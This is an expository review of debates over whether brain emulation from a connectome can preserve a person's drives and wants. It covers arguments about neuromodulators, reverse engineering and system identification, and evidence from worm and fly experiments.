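2. These chemicals affect feeling and motivation. Doctors treat low mood with drugs that act on serotonin rather than on connections, and levels of testosterone help to predict aggression.
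3. Two brains could therefore have the same connectome and differ psychologically.
4. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and being motivated has an unpleasant side that pushes a person to act.
5. If feelings depend on biology that an upload lacks, the upload has no motivation.
6. An intelligence without motivation does nothing of its own accord. Its owners could not simply give it goals, because the attraction of emulation was that nobody would have to understand the brain well enough to do so.

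He adds that such an upload might not even have beliefs. On many theories, a mental state is a belief partly because it combines with desires to cause action, so a mind with no desires would have no beliefs either. Uploads would then be "giant calculators" that people could neither control nor understand.

More modestly, Mandelbaum also expects a connectome to leave out traits people see in themselves, such as being energetic, calm or patient. He asks whether a copy would still be the same person if it were "a sickly sloth" and the original were bursting with energy. This worry applies whether or not the copy feels anything, and it concerns changes that a spouse or an employer would be more likely to notice.

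He is much less worried about the lack of a body. He thinks anyone able to copy a brain could also supply it with senses, limbs and surroundings.

### Below the neuron, or beyond computation

Many philosophers who expect emulation to work are functionalists. They hold that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. On this view, a silicon brain could have beliefs if its states had the right causes and effects. Mandelbaum argues that if chemistry matters to the mind, functionalists have to choose between two positions.

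They can become what he calls subneural functionalists, who hold that the parts that play the important roles are smaller than neurons, perhaps far smaller, and that a computer model that included them would still have a mind. Or they can give up functionalism for part of the mind and accept a biological theory of consciousness, on which experience depends on the brain's particular biological machinery. A computer model would then have no experiences, however detailed it was.

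Mandelbaum considers even subneural functionalism "rather destructive" to the hopes for emulation. The finer the necessary detail, the more researchers must know and copy, and modelling every molecule would be hopeless. But the chemicals he lists are no reason to go that far, because Level 6 includes all of them as concentrations rather than as individual molecules. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom had also rated undiscovered neuromodulators as very likely to be needed, so they had accepted Mandelbaum's objection to a bare connectome years before he made it.

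The biological theory would be a bigger problem for brain emulation if it were true. Mandelbaum reports two arguments for it by the philosopher Ned Block. One starts from the fact that nobody can explain how a pattern of firing neurons could be the experience of seeing red. Mandelbaum doesn't see how this supports the biological theory, since that theory explains the experience no better.

Block's other argument rests on a memory experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If they are then signalled to report one row, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a signal, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that people consciously see all the letters but can report only a few, and therefore that being conscious is not the same as being available for report. Even if he is right, the experiment concerns how experience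 relates to report, not whether serotonin or any other substance is necessary for experience.

Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a serious candidate. He also discusses two other theories that would allow an emulation to be conscious. On the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a thought about it. On the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when many other processes, such as speech and reasoning, can use it.

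### Three separate claims about chemistry

Suppose a scan shows a synapse of strength *w*. In a very simple model, the synapse's working strength at a given moment is *w* × *g*(*c*, *r*), where *c* is the concentration of a neuromodulator, *r* is the number of receptors for it, and *g* is a function that is the same for all cells of a given type.

- To claim that chemistry affects wanting is to claim that *g* varies, so that a change in *c* or *r* can change what the circuit does.
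- To claim that researchers must measure chemistry in each individual is to claim that *c* or *r* differs between people in a lasting way, that the difference alters what they want, and that nobody could work it out from the wiring.
- To claim that no computer model could include chemistry is to claim that no rule *g* exists that a computer could calculate, however complicated.

Evidence from the crab, the worm and the effects of drugs leaves little doubt that chemistry affects wanting. Mandelbaum gives no reason to think a computer could not model this chemistry. He even grants, for the sake of argument, that a computer could in principle calculate every event in the brain.

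The case for using levels 6 and 7 to preserve a particular person thus depends mainly on the claim about individuals, for which the evidence is weaker. A sedative calms most people who take it, but this doesn't show that calm people are calm because of unusual chemistry. Neurons themselves release most neuromodulators. If a calm woman's wiring maintains her neuromodulator concentrations, an emulation with the same wiring could produce the same concentrations without anyone having measured hers.

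Testosterone is a better example because it comes from outside the brain and its level differs between people. A blood test before the scan could measure that level, but not the number of receptors in each part of the brain. Two people with equal levels might respond differently because their receptor numbers differ. Receptor numbers are probably the strongest candidate for an individual difference that a wiring scan would miss.

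### Would an upload without feelings act?

A model with the wrong chemistry might still have motivation. If its builders used average values for dopamine, it might want roughly what people in general want, perhaps more or less strongly than the original person did. A model with no neuromodulators might well be inert, but its builders would notice and could add them. Mandelbaum's conclusion that an upload would do nothing, however detailed its chemistry, depends on both the claim that desire requires feeling and the biological theory of consciousness.

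These claims are about experience, and it is hard to see how their truth would change an emulation's behaviour. An emulation that includes the thirst-sensing neurons of the hypothalamus, the signals they send, and the effect of those signals on a virtual body will go and drink when that body runs short of water. If the biological theory is true, it will drink without feeling thirst, and some philosophers would refuse to call its state a desire. The missing feeling could stop it from drinking only if feelings changed what happens in the brain in a way that no computer could calculate, and Mandelbaum has assumed that a computer could calculate everything that happens in the brain.

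Mandelbaum comes close to conceding that a copied drive could be enough to make a machine act. In a footnote about the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips, he writes that one must suppose either that it has a motivation or that someone gave it that function. If a function is enough to make it act, a copied drive could be enough too.

Whether emulations have feelings matters for how people ought to treat them, and for anyone who hopes to survive by becoming one. Someone deciding whether to trust an emulation of an official needs to know instead whether it will act on the official's priorities and hold to them as firmly, which depends on how accurate the model is.

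### What the mappers concede

Mandelbaum also quotes Joshua Morgan and Jeff Lichtman, who defended connectomics in their 2013 paper *Why Not Connectomics?* They acknowledge that a connectome lacks electrical connections and the steroids from the adrenal glands and sex organs, and that drugs can bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations "probably without any modification to the connectome". Mandelbaum thinks they see the problem but perhaps not its consequences.

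Morgan and Lichtman answer the critics that, despite these limits, maps of synapses will reveal essential features of neural circuits that scientists could not otherwise reach. This is a good reply to scientists who doubt that mapping is worth the effort, but it doesn't address whether a map is enough to copy a person. Morgan and Lichtman could doubt that too without giving up anything they defend. Jain and Lichtman (2026) similarly call the complete map of synapses "the foundational blueprint of brain function", which leaves open how much else a working brain requires.

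Other neuroscientists are more critical of talk of uploading. Jekely Lab's lecture slides, *On connectome-body models, hype and what we can learn from simple circuits*, list the idea of uploading people from a human connectome among the field's excesses. The slides raise questions about the type of each synapse, the variety of receptors, the molecular state of the neuron's branches, and "100 layers of neuromodulators" that electron microscopes cannot show.

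### Keeping the molecules as a precaution

As a precaution, brain preservers want to keep as much molecular structure as possible, even though many of them seem to believe that wiring is probably enough.

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports on a questionnaire that 22 current and former practitioners answered between April and June 2025. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memory lies primarily in connections and synaptic strengths rather than in molecular or subcellular details. The one respondent who did not choose a standard answer also agreed, but added that such details "should not be ignored".

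The practitioners also considered which measurements would make them more than 95% confident that a preserved brain had kept the information critical for personal identity and most long-term memories. Evidence that the connections were traceable would convince 81%. Measurements of the locations of molecules such as proteins and RNA would convince 43%, and 19% would not accept any indirect measure. One respondent suggested recording the location, number and types of receptors on neurons, which is the quantity *r* in the formula above.

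The organisers recruited this small group through their own networks and a conference on the subject. Its answers provide little evidence about which molecules matter, and none about motives in particular. However, the argument for caution doesn't need much agreement. Preserving molecules that turn out to be irrelevant wastes some effort, but lost molecules can't be recovered if they turn out to matter. The choice would be difficult only if a method kept more molecules at the expense of the wiring.

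The brain's molecules have to be recorded as well as preserved. Hayworth's imagined scan would destroy the receptors without recording them. A cautious researcher would therefore keep a preserved brain in storage until a scanner could record both its receptors and its synapses.

### More parameters, or a harder problem?

Supporters of emulation can reply that neuromodulators add parameters to a model but not a new kind of difficulty. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a model of the body's chemistry to be involved but relatively simple, unless it had to include interactions between proteins. Modellers can already represent a neuromodulator by multiplying the strengths of many synapses by a common factor, and even this crude method lets one network produce several behaviours. Biologists are also filling in the missing data for small animals. The Transmitter reported on a new map of where each neuropeptide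 and its matching receptor sit in the roundworm's 302 neurons.

Describing brain chemistry need not add much data. Recording how sensitive each of the brain's 86 billion neurons is to each of 200 neuromodulators, at 10 bits per value, would take about 20 terabytes, or roughly 1% of the 2 petabytes needed to describe the synapses. The total would be higher if sensitivity varied along a neuron's branches, but storage is unlikely to be the obstacle.

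The reply works only if there is scale separation inside the cell, meaning that a short rule such as *g* can accurately summarise the reactions a neuromodulator sets off. If the outcome depends on the detailed state of many proteins, the model would need to be at level 7 or beyond, where Sandberg doubted that the computing would ever be feasible.

Combinations of neuromodulators could be a worse problem. Brains use them in mixtures, and 200 neuromodulators form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. If researchers can predict a mixture's effect from those of its components, they need about 200 measurements for each cell type. If many mixtures have effects that can't be predicted this way, no laboratory could test them all, and a model that behaves correctly in the states researchers have studied might still fail in a rare one, such as grief or panic.

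Emulators would also have to obtain the values specific to each person, or show that average values do no harm. An electron microscope does not show which cells a neuromodulator affects, but a scan that identified receptors would. Because cells keep changing their receptor numbers after the scan, the emulation would also need the rules for those changes. Researchers can learn these rules from other brains if they are the same in everyone, but they might depend on a person's history, such as years of heavy drinking. In that case, an emulation that relied on receptor counts from the day of the scan would have the right cravings at first and perhaps the wrong ones a year later.

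## The view that the brain's functions must be understood before they can be copied

People who hold the third main view think nobody can say how much detail an emulation of a part of the brain needs until they know what that part is for. For example, some neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex carry receptors for the hormone oxytocin. Someone building an emulation who doesn't know what those receptors do for the mouse can't tell whether leaving them out would change anything important, and people who hold this view consider that situation normal.

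The example comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes (2023) argues that researchers will have to answer hundreds or thousands of such questions before anyone can upload a person.

### Two routes to an upload

Byrnes compares two routes that both begin with mapping a human connectome and collecting as much other data as possible, which he expects to be the slow and expensive part. On the route he prefers, researchers then work out how the brain functions. If they find that the scan missed something essential, they go back and measure it. On the other route, which he associates with Hanson and David Dalrymple (davidad), researchers measure how each kind of neuron turns inputs into outputs, combine those measurements with the map, and run the result without knowing what any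 circuit accomplishes.

Without reverse engineering, the emulation's code would be a list of numbered neurons, each with a profile of properties and a set of connections. Reverse engineering would instead produce code resembling a complicated machine-learning program, with readable variables such as "value function" and "immune system status vector". The person's experiences, beliefs and desires would still be stored in enormous, unreadable tables of numbers from the scan. Byrnes wants researchers to understand how human brains come to want things, rather than what one person wants.

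A quantity that a brain scan missed is easy to measure later only if it is the same in everyone. If it varies from person to person, it must be measured in the original brain, and a destructive scan may have left nothing to measure.

### Four mechanisms that are hard to find from below

A mother rat's milk comes in pulses while her young suckle. *Emergent Synchronous Bursting of Oxytocin Neuronal Network*, a 2008 paper, models the roughly 9,000 neurons that cause these pulses. Each neuron normally fires one to three times a second, out of step with the rest. During suckling, about every five minutes, they all burst together, each firing 50 to 150 spikes within a few seconds, and release a pulse of oxytocin into the blood. According to the review *Beyond lactation*, Wakerley and Lincoln recorded such bursts in the 1970s and found that pressure in the mammary gland rose about ten seconds after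 each one.

Researchers had to explain how the neurons fire in sync, since neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. In the 2008 model, their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals, also release oxytocin, which affects neighbouring cells. Byrnes points out that this explanation took decades, even though researchers could reach the cells unusually easily and knew exactly what they had to reproduce. Someone starting from the function could have written a rule to release a pulse of oxytocin every few minutes during suckling.

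*Bifurcations of Emergent Bursting in a Neuronal Network* describes a later version of the model that has only 48 cells and still reproduces some odd features of the reflex. For example, extra spikes between bursts can delay the next burst by using up stored oxytocin. So these cells can be summarized simply, as emulation requires, but nobody could have derived the summary from a wiring diagram.

An emulated mother without the milk reflex would presumably love her child as before, since the reflex is not a motivation. But the neurons that drive it are in the hypothalamus, and most of what that region does is harder to observe than milk release, which can be measured with a pressure gauge. Researchers trying to model loneliness from hypothalamic cells would have no comparable way to check whether they had succeeded.

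Taste aversion is closer to motivation, because the animal learns a dislike. A rodent that falls ill after trying a new flavour just once can learn to avoid it, as Yiannakas and Rosenblum (2017) explain in *The Insula and Taste Learning*. The illness may come hours after the meal, so the brain has to keep some trace of the taste until then. In *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association in the insular cortex*, Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found two such traces in rats. The strong one lasts about three hours. The weak one lasts up to eight, but forms only if the strong one does.

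Byrnes concludes that researchers who assume a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds may collect data they can't make sense of. An emulation without the traces would keep the aversions the person had when scanned, but could not acquire new ones in the same way. Byrnes accepts that few people would miss this ability, but he suspects that many other mechanisms also span hours. If some of them help people form a liking for a place or a companion, an emulated person without them would stop developing tastes normally.

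Neurons may also store information in the nucleus through lasting changes in gene expression. Byrnes believes that human learning takes place mainly at synapses, but he suspects that changes in the nucleus matter too. If a simulated brain region responded too weakly to reward, the cause could be unmeasured gene expression, a wrong receptor count or a wiring mistake, and researchers could not tell which from the weak response alone. Someone who knew the region's function could work out what is lost by omitting gene expression, and perhaps find a substitute.

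The modeller might not notice a mismatch in temperament. An emulation that took slightly less pleasure in things than the original person would still be believable, so it would seem to work.

Slow receptors pose the most general problem. According to Byrnes, the chains of reactions they start can have almost any effect on a neuron over any length of time. They can alter how its synapses change during learning, which genes it uses or how much neuropeptide it makes. Researchers trying to copy the brain without first understanding its functions would have to trace these chains by experiment in every kind of neuron that has them.

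Some hunger-related neurons in the mouse hypothalamus carry a slow receptor called Brs3. Li, Butler and colleagues (2026) found that silencing these neurons caused weight gain, and that the neurons reduce feeding through their connections to a region of the brainstem. Researchers can establish this much about the cells' role in appetite without tracing every reaction inside them, and Byrnes recommends starting with function in this way. To copy a particular mouse's appetite, researchers would still have to find out how strongly its own cells respond.

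### Kinds of part and kinds of function

Uploading without understanding looks attractive if the brain builds a huge variety of machines from a few kinds of component, because measuring the components would be much less work than understanding the machines. Byrnes suspects that there are about as many kinds of component as functions. One of his examples is the "synaptic triad" in the thalamus, where three neurons meet instead of the usual two and one of them sends its signal from a dendrite. His other examples are a lobster's stomach circuit, glia whose gene activity follows a daily rhythm, and the roundworm, whose full behaviour nobody has reproduced from its neurons.

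He puts the number of functional parts at no more than the low thousands. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and these must specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. But the same genes specify the kinds of neuron, so a similar limit should apply to the number of kinds. If both numbers are in the low thousands, comparing them gives no strong reason to prefer either route.

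*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) reports that neuron types are most diverse in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, not in the cortex or cerebellum, which have the most neurons. The paper proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum form a "learning subsystem" built from repeated modules, while the deep structures form a "steering subsystem". A fairly short list of cell types might therefore be enough to reproduce most of what a person knows, but reproducing their drives would require a much longer one.

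In comments on the essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes describes the steering subsystem as a few thousand groups of neurons with peculiar functions, such as tracking loneliness. He estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take three centuries. He hopes connectomes will speed this up by showing which groups to study first. If the groups have much the same functions in everyone, researchers would also need to understand each one only once.

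Byrnes also argues from computing power. He says the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game Pong at normal speed if it simulates individual transistors. Programmers avoid this problem by reproducing the game's logic, and he thinks people building brain emulations will have to do the same with the brain.

### Uploads whose drives can be altered

Byrnes says he would like to be wrong about this. He imagines an opaque program, a "binary blob", that perfectly simulates a kind and intelligent adult and mostly breaks if anyone changes it. Its owners could run many fast copies and give them time to work out how to build advanced AI safely, but they could do nothing else with the program.

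Reverse engineering would produce an upload that can do the same work, but its owners would also know which parts supply its drives. They might give it ten times as many cortical neurons, or replace its innate drives with a single drive to maximise share price. A secret project with good controls might avoid such experiments, but Byrnes expects that other people would try them if the researchers published their methods.

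An opaque copy might offer less protection than he hopes. People already change their motivation with drugs whose effects on the brain they barely understand. In a level 6 model, an owner could raise the dopamine concentration by changing a number. Crude chemical changes like this probably wouldn't break the program, though random changes might.

Researchers who could alter drives could also repair them. If the emulation of the woman who stopped drinking woke with a craving for alcohol twice as strong as hers, then to correct it without disturbing something else, researchers would need to know how the craving arises.

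### Koene and the choice of signals

Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, also thinks that one must decide what would count as a satisfactory emulation before choosing its level of detail. In a 2014 interview, Luke Muehlhauser asked him what level an emulation would need to take over a person's social role. Koene replied that the roadmap from the 2007 workshop, which he had attended, concentrated on scanning and did not explicitly address system identification, the task of inferring a system's rules from its inputs and outputs.

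To identify a system, a researcher draws a box around some piece of the brain, chooses which signals going in and out are of interest, and looks for a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. For a component on a computer chip, the interesting signals are voltages above or below a threshold, and the researcher can ignore the heat it gives off. Koene's main example is Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, which uses a formula called a Volterra expansion. If *x* is the input and *y* the output, it has the form

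*y*(*t*) = *k*₀ + Σ *k*₁(*a*) *x*(*t* − *a*) + ΣΣ *k*₂(*a*, *b*) *x*(*t* − *a*) *x*(*t* − *b*) + …

The single sum adds the effects of individual past inputs. The double sum adds the effects of pairs, so two spikes close together can have more than twice the effect of one. Researchers estimate the *k* values from recordings and don't need a theory of what the hippocampus is for.

Modellers have to decide how far back the sums should reach. With steps of one millisecond, a window of one second requires 1,000 values for single inputs and about 500,000 for pairs. A window of eight hours, long enough for the weaker taste trace in rats, requires 29 million values for single inputs and more than 400 trillion for pairs. A modeller who knows about the trace can replace all of these values with one slowly fading variable, but one who doesn't will probably choose a short window and miss the trace.

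Koene suspects that an emulation will combine several levels of detail. The timing and pattern of spikes may often be enough, but some places will need more, for example to distinguish types of receptor. He thinks it less likely that anyone will have to map every protein in an entire brain.

Whether a model preserves a person's wants depends heavily on which signals it is built to predict. A model of the former drinker could predict her speech and movements over one minute very accurately and still omit whatever brings the craving back on a bad evening. Predicting her conduct over a year would require modelling that cause too.

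As a test, Koene suggests dividing a piece of tissue into small subsystems, identifying each one, and checking whether the reassembled model works like the original tissue. He warns that this will be hard to validate if researchers choose the pieces arbitrarily, and recommends starting with something like the retina. By 2021, he had moved closer to Byrnes's view, saying on the podcast Brain Inspired that to test a model, its builders must understand a great deal about how human brains work, though not everything about the person being emulated.

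### Copying a person from behaviour

If only inputs and outputs matter, one can treat the whole person as a black box. Jacob Cannell proposed something like this in a comment on Byrnes's essay. A network trained on enough of a system's inputs and outputs can recover part of the structure that produced them, a process called distillation. Cannell argues that networks trained on pictures with human descriptions have already learned part of human vision this way.

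He would begin with a mouse in a laboratory full of cameras and sensors. Researchers would build a matching virtual laboratory and train a network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved like the real one. They would then train another network to predict the first network's settings from a brain scan, so that later copies could draw on both behaviour and anatomy. Neuroscience would help researchers design the network, but they would not need to model individual receptors.

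The best argument for this approach is that it starts from what a person chooses. A person's caution may come from synapses, receptors or glands, but it affects their decisions in each case, and a network trained on enough of those decisions should become cautious too. Sandberg offers some support in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion of Dalrymple's ideas. He guesses that the simplest way to fake many of a thing's properties is to be that thing, a principle he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People could also collect more of the relevant data. In a 2024 interview, the writer Gwern spoke of the need to record preferences, judgments and autobiographical detail before they vanish.

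The approach is weakest for wants that seldom show in behaviour. Suppose the former drinker drinks only when her craving is stronger than her resolve. If she never drinks in ten years of recordings, we can infer only that her resolve was stronger each time. A network that learned a craving of 1 and a resolve of 9 would fit the recordings as well as one that learned a craving of 8 and the same resolve. If a bereavement added 2 to the craving, the first copy would stay sober and the second would drink. Hesitation outside a bar or a remark to a friend might help distinguish the two, but such signs are rare and a network could easily fail to learn from them.

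Participants in the 2023 discussion considered training a large network to predict neural activity, much as language models predict words. Lisa Thiergart, a researcher who had written about emulation, worried that the network might match a person's inputs and outputs while working differently inside, and so behave unpredictably in new situations. Dalrymple thought neural activity would reveal more than words do about how behaviour arises, but he still expected the network to make mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

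Using machine learning only to fill gaps in a biological model carries the same risk to a lesser degree. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that it is much easier to find a component that works than to find the one humans have. If the missing component governed how strongly a person reacts to an insult, for example, a network could fill the gap with a reasonable reaction that differs from the person's own.

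### Dalrymple's proposal

Dalrymple's plan keeps the biology but doesn't require understanding most of the brain's functions. He presented it at a Foresight Institute workshop and said it might produce human uploads before 2040 if funding were unlimited.

He argues from the brain's speed that most of the cell's interior can be ignored. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap of a synapse, so all other signals must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes, so he concludes that membranes and synapses do all the brain's cognitive processing.

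He doubts Seung's idea that a neuron's shape reveals its type and therefore its behaviour, because learning changes the density of receptors at individual synapses. Membranes also contain many kinds of protein that respond to signals in different ways, and he bets that at least dozens of these differ enough to matter. He puts the chance that membrane proteins will be an obstacle at about 70%, and the chance that glia will be one at about 30%.

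To measure the proteins, technicians would swell the tissue to 11 times its size in each direction and attach fluorescent barcodes. A nervous system of 1,400 cubic centimetres would grow to about 1.9 cubic metres. Scanning it in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. Learning more about neurons could reduce that cost. If synapse size and cell shape turn out to predict receptor densities, X-ray machines could do the imaging for about $3 billion.

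Dalrymple also answers Byrnes's complaint that modellers cannot tell whether they have measured the right things. Researchers would grow organoids, which are small clumps of human neurons, record their activity, and then slice and scan them. They could then check whether a model built from the scan predicts the recorded activity, without needing to know what any circuit is for.

But an organoid has no behaviour, so this test cannot show whether the remaining errors would matter to an animal or a person. Sandberg also worried that researchers might keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data well. Working on circuits with a known function avoids part of this problem. The neuroscientist Ila Fiete says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that early studies show promise in using a connectome, existing knowledge of the circuit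 and machine learning to infer what single neurons do. She adds that the challenge is to do this for a whole brain, because nobody knows exactly what most of its circuits do.

The argument from speed is least convincing for motivation. In the thirst experiment, mice reacted quickly to the smell that signalled water, but whether they reacted at all depended on a slow change in their bodies.

Freezing such slow settings might be good enough for a short run. One reader of the discussion imagined uploading a mathematics medallist just before an exam, and thought the upload might do about as well as the person even if its synapses could not change. A frozen copy of the former drinker might likewise accurately describe what she wants today, but it could not become fond of someone new.

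Dalrymple accepts much of this. He wrote in reply that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He no longer pursues uploading, partly because he doubts that even uploads able to learn would be enough to avert the dangers of AI. When asked what he would do with a billion dollars, he included a much smaller project, finishing the upload of the roundworm.

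## Does wiring fix what an animal wants? Evidence from worms and flies

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published their wiring in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues count ten complete worm connectomes, which cover both sexes and five stages of development. Researchers are still some way from working out what the worm will do from its wiring, which suggests that wiring alone is not enough. In *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, Emmons (2024) writes that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour remain incompletely described and that the functions of many of its neurons are still unknown.

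Worms are well suited to testing whether wiring predicts how signals travel through a brain. Fruit flies allow a test more relevant to personality, because flies with almost the same genes, raised in the same conditions, still differ in their habits, and researchers can search their brains for the cause.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how the other neurons in a worm's head respond when one neuron becomes active. They bred worms whose neurons all make two proteins. One activates the neuron when light hits it, and the other glows more brightly as calcium rises in the cell, a sign of activity. They held each worm still but awake, shone a spot of light on a single neuron for a fraction of a second, and recorded the other neurons' responses. They targeted a new neuron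 every 30 seconds. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The true number is probably higher, because this count includes only consistent responses. In many pairs, the second neuron responded on some trials but not others, and the size, timing and even direction of its response could vary between trials and worms.

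To find out what the wiring would have led one to expect, the team built a computer model of the same neurons. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome, estimated from gene expression whether it excites or inhibits, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs that responded strongly in the model also tended to respond more strongly in the worm, so the wiring was informative. The overall fit was poor, however. The usual measure of fit is

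*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The wiring model scored below 0.

The researchers might have misjudged the strength or sign of the connections. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide. The researchers therefore let a computer choose the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, using only connections in the wiring diagram. The fit improved but remained poor. This counts more heavily against the wiring view than the first result, because even the best-fitting strengths and signs could not make up for what the diagram left out. However, the fitting used simplified neurons, and more realistic ones might have done better.

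The team then tested 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31. Neurons need this protein to release neuropeptides, and chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, from packets that can empty away from synapses. The wiring predicted signals better in the mutants than in ordinary worms, but still not well. Chemical signalling through the fluid between cells therefore accounted for part of the signals that the wiring had failed to predict.

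The neuron RID shows how much a wiring diagram can leave out. It has few outgoing connections, all weak, but many neurons respond when it becomes active, including ADL, the pheromone-sensing neuron that takes part in both approach and avoidance. The shortest wired route from RID to ADL has three steps and relies on single contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms. In the mutants, ADL's response shrank or disappeared.

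Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that signalled in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, which makes them candidates for communication entirely outside synapses. These signals were about as quick as the others, and some neuropeptide signals took effect in under a second. That weakens Dalrymple's argument that a brain has no time for chemicals to travel further than across a synapse, though the argument could still hold for people, who have far larger brains and often react in a fraction of a second. Randi and colleagues suggest that neuropeptides may be unusually well suited to fast signalling in such a small animal.

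The modified worms crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their brains may not have signalled normally. The wiring also came from different worms than the ones under the microscope, so some of the mismatch could be real variation between individuals, which a scan of the same worm would have captured.

Raw synapse counts poorly predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. A model based on the wiring did somewhat better, and a simulation built from signals measured in stimulation experiments did best.

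### A second network made of neuropeptides

If so much signalling bypasses the synapses, anyone building an emulation would want a map of it. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, produced a first draft by combining three kinds of data. Laboratory tests had shown which neuropeptides activate which receptors, gene-expression data showed which neurons make each peptide and receptor, and electron microscopy showed where those neurons run. They drew a link from one neuron to another if the first makes a peptide, the second makes a matching receptor, and the two lie close enough together.

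To decide how close two neurons must be for a peptide to pass between them, they tested whether the neurons have to touch. If so, every neuron with a given receptor should touch a source of its peptide, since the receptor would otherwise be useless. For 21 of the 23 receptors they examined, at least one neuron did not. They therefore drew two versions of the map, one allowing signals within the same bundle of nerve fibres and the other allowing them throughout the same region of the body.

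The resulting network is far denser than the wiring. Of all possible links between neurons, 34% are present in the first version and 44% in the second, compared with 2.5% for chemical synapses. Only 4% to 5% of the pairs with a peptide link also share a synapse, but roughly two thirds of the 2,300 or so synaptic connections have a possible peptide link alongside them. Eighteen combinations of peptide and receptor connect AVD, a neuron involved in backing away, with PQR, which senses oxygen. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, so a synaptic diagram would leave them isolated, but on the peptide map they exchange many signals with the rest of the nervous system.

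These are possible links. The map does not show when a neuron releases its peptides, how much it releases, or whether enough arrives to have an effect. It may also be incomplete, because the worm has about 150 genes for known or likely peptide receptors and the tests had found partners for only about a third of them.

Together, the two worm projects make a strong case against a model that contains only synapses. They provide much less evidence on whether researchers must measure each individual's chemistry. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues took their gene-expression data from a reference atlas of worm neurons, so their map consists of generic values. It could therefore become part of the standard description of each cell type, as could the effects of the crab's modulators. Researchers would need to study how individuals differ to find out whether generic values are enough.

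### Flies with the same genes and different habits

In a long-used experiment, a fly walks on a platform surrounded by water, with a tall black stripe on either side. It cannot reach the stripes, so it walks back and forth between them. Some flies keep to a narrow, straight path, while others wander widely. When researchers tested the same flies three times on alternate days, the width of each fly's path was similar each time, with a correlation of about 0.75 between days.

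Genes did not explain the differences. Flies from strains inbred for 20 generations varied as much as ordinary flies. When the researchers mated narrow walkers with each other and wide walkers with each other, both sets of offspring showed the same full range of paths.

The researchers found a cause in the dorsal cluster neurons, a group of visual cells whose fibres cross from one side of the brain to the other. As the brain develops, partly random interactions between neighbouring cells determine which of two visual areas each fibre ends in. As a result, many flies have more of these fibres in one area on one side of the brain than on the other. The team filmed 103 flies, then traced these neurons in each one and compared 37 anatomical features with 36 measures of behaviour. The more lopsided a fly's wiring, the narrower its path, with a correlation of −0.67. A correlation this strong in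 103 animals is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so many comparisons.

The asymmetry explains about 45% of the variation, which is the square of the correlation. This understates the result, because some of the variation comes from passing fluctuations that no lasting feature of the brain could predict. If a fly's path on one day correlates at 0.75 with its path on another, those fluctuations make up about a quarter of the variation, and the asymmetry would account for about 60% of the lasting difference between flies.

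Further experiments support a causal link. When the researchers silenced the dorsal cluster neurons, the correlation between asymmetry and path width fell to almost zero. Covering one eye of the flies that wandered most made their vision lopsided and narrowed their paths. In the published version, the team also reported that making the neurons themselves asymmetric was enough to improve how well flies kept to their target.

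This is about the strongest current evidence for the wiring view. A scan would show the asymmetry, and an emulation built from an average fly would lose it. But all the flies were heading for the same stripes, so the wiring influenced how directly they walked rather than whether they wanted to go.

A choice between odours comes closer to a preference. In *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025) put genetically identical flies in small tunnels with a different unpleasant odour at each end. They adjusted the concentrations so that the average fly spent half its time at each end, which made individual preferences easy to see. They then recorded activity in the receptor neurons, which detect odours, and the projection neurons, which carry the receptor neurons' signals deeper into the brain.

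Activity in the projection neurons predicted a fly's choice, but activity in the receptor neurons did not. The best predictor was how strongly one group of projection neurons responded compared with another. To check whether this activity was just an after-effect of what each fly had recently smelled, the researchers gave 27 other flies the same sequences of odours without letting them choose. The activity of those flies' neurons did not reflect the sequence they had received.

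Because the difference appeared between the two kinds of neuron, the team examined the synapses that join them by measuring the density of Bruchpilot, a protein found where a neuron releases its transmitter.

| What researchers measured in each fly | Behaviour | Number of flies | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right asymmetry of dorsal cluster neurons | Width of path | 103 | about 45% |
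| Activity of projection neurons | Choice of odour | 69 | 20% |
| Density of Bruchpilot at the synapses | Choice of odour | 53 | 8.8% |
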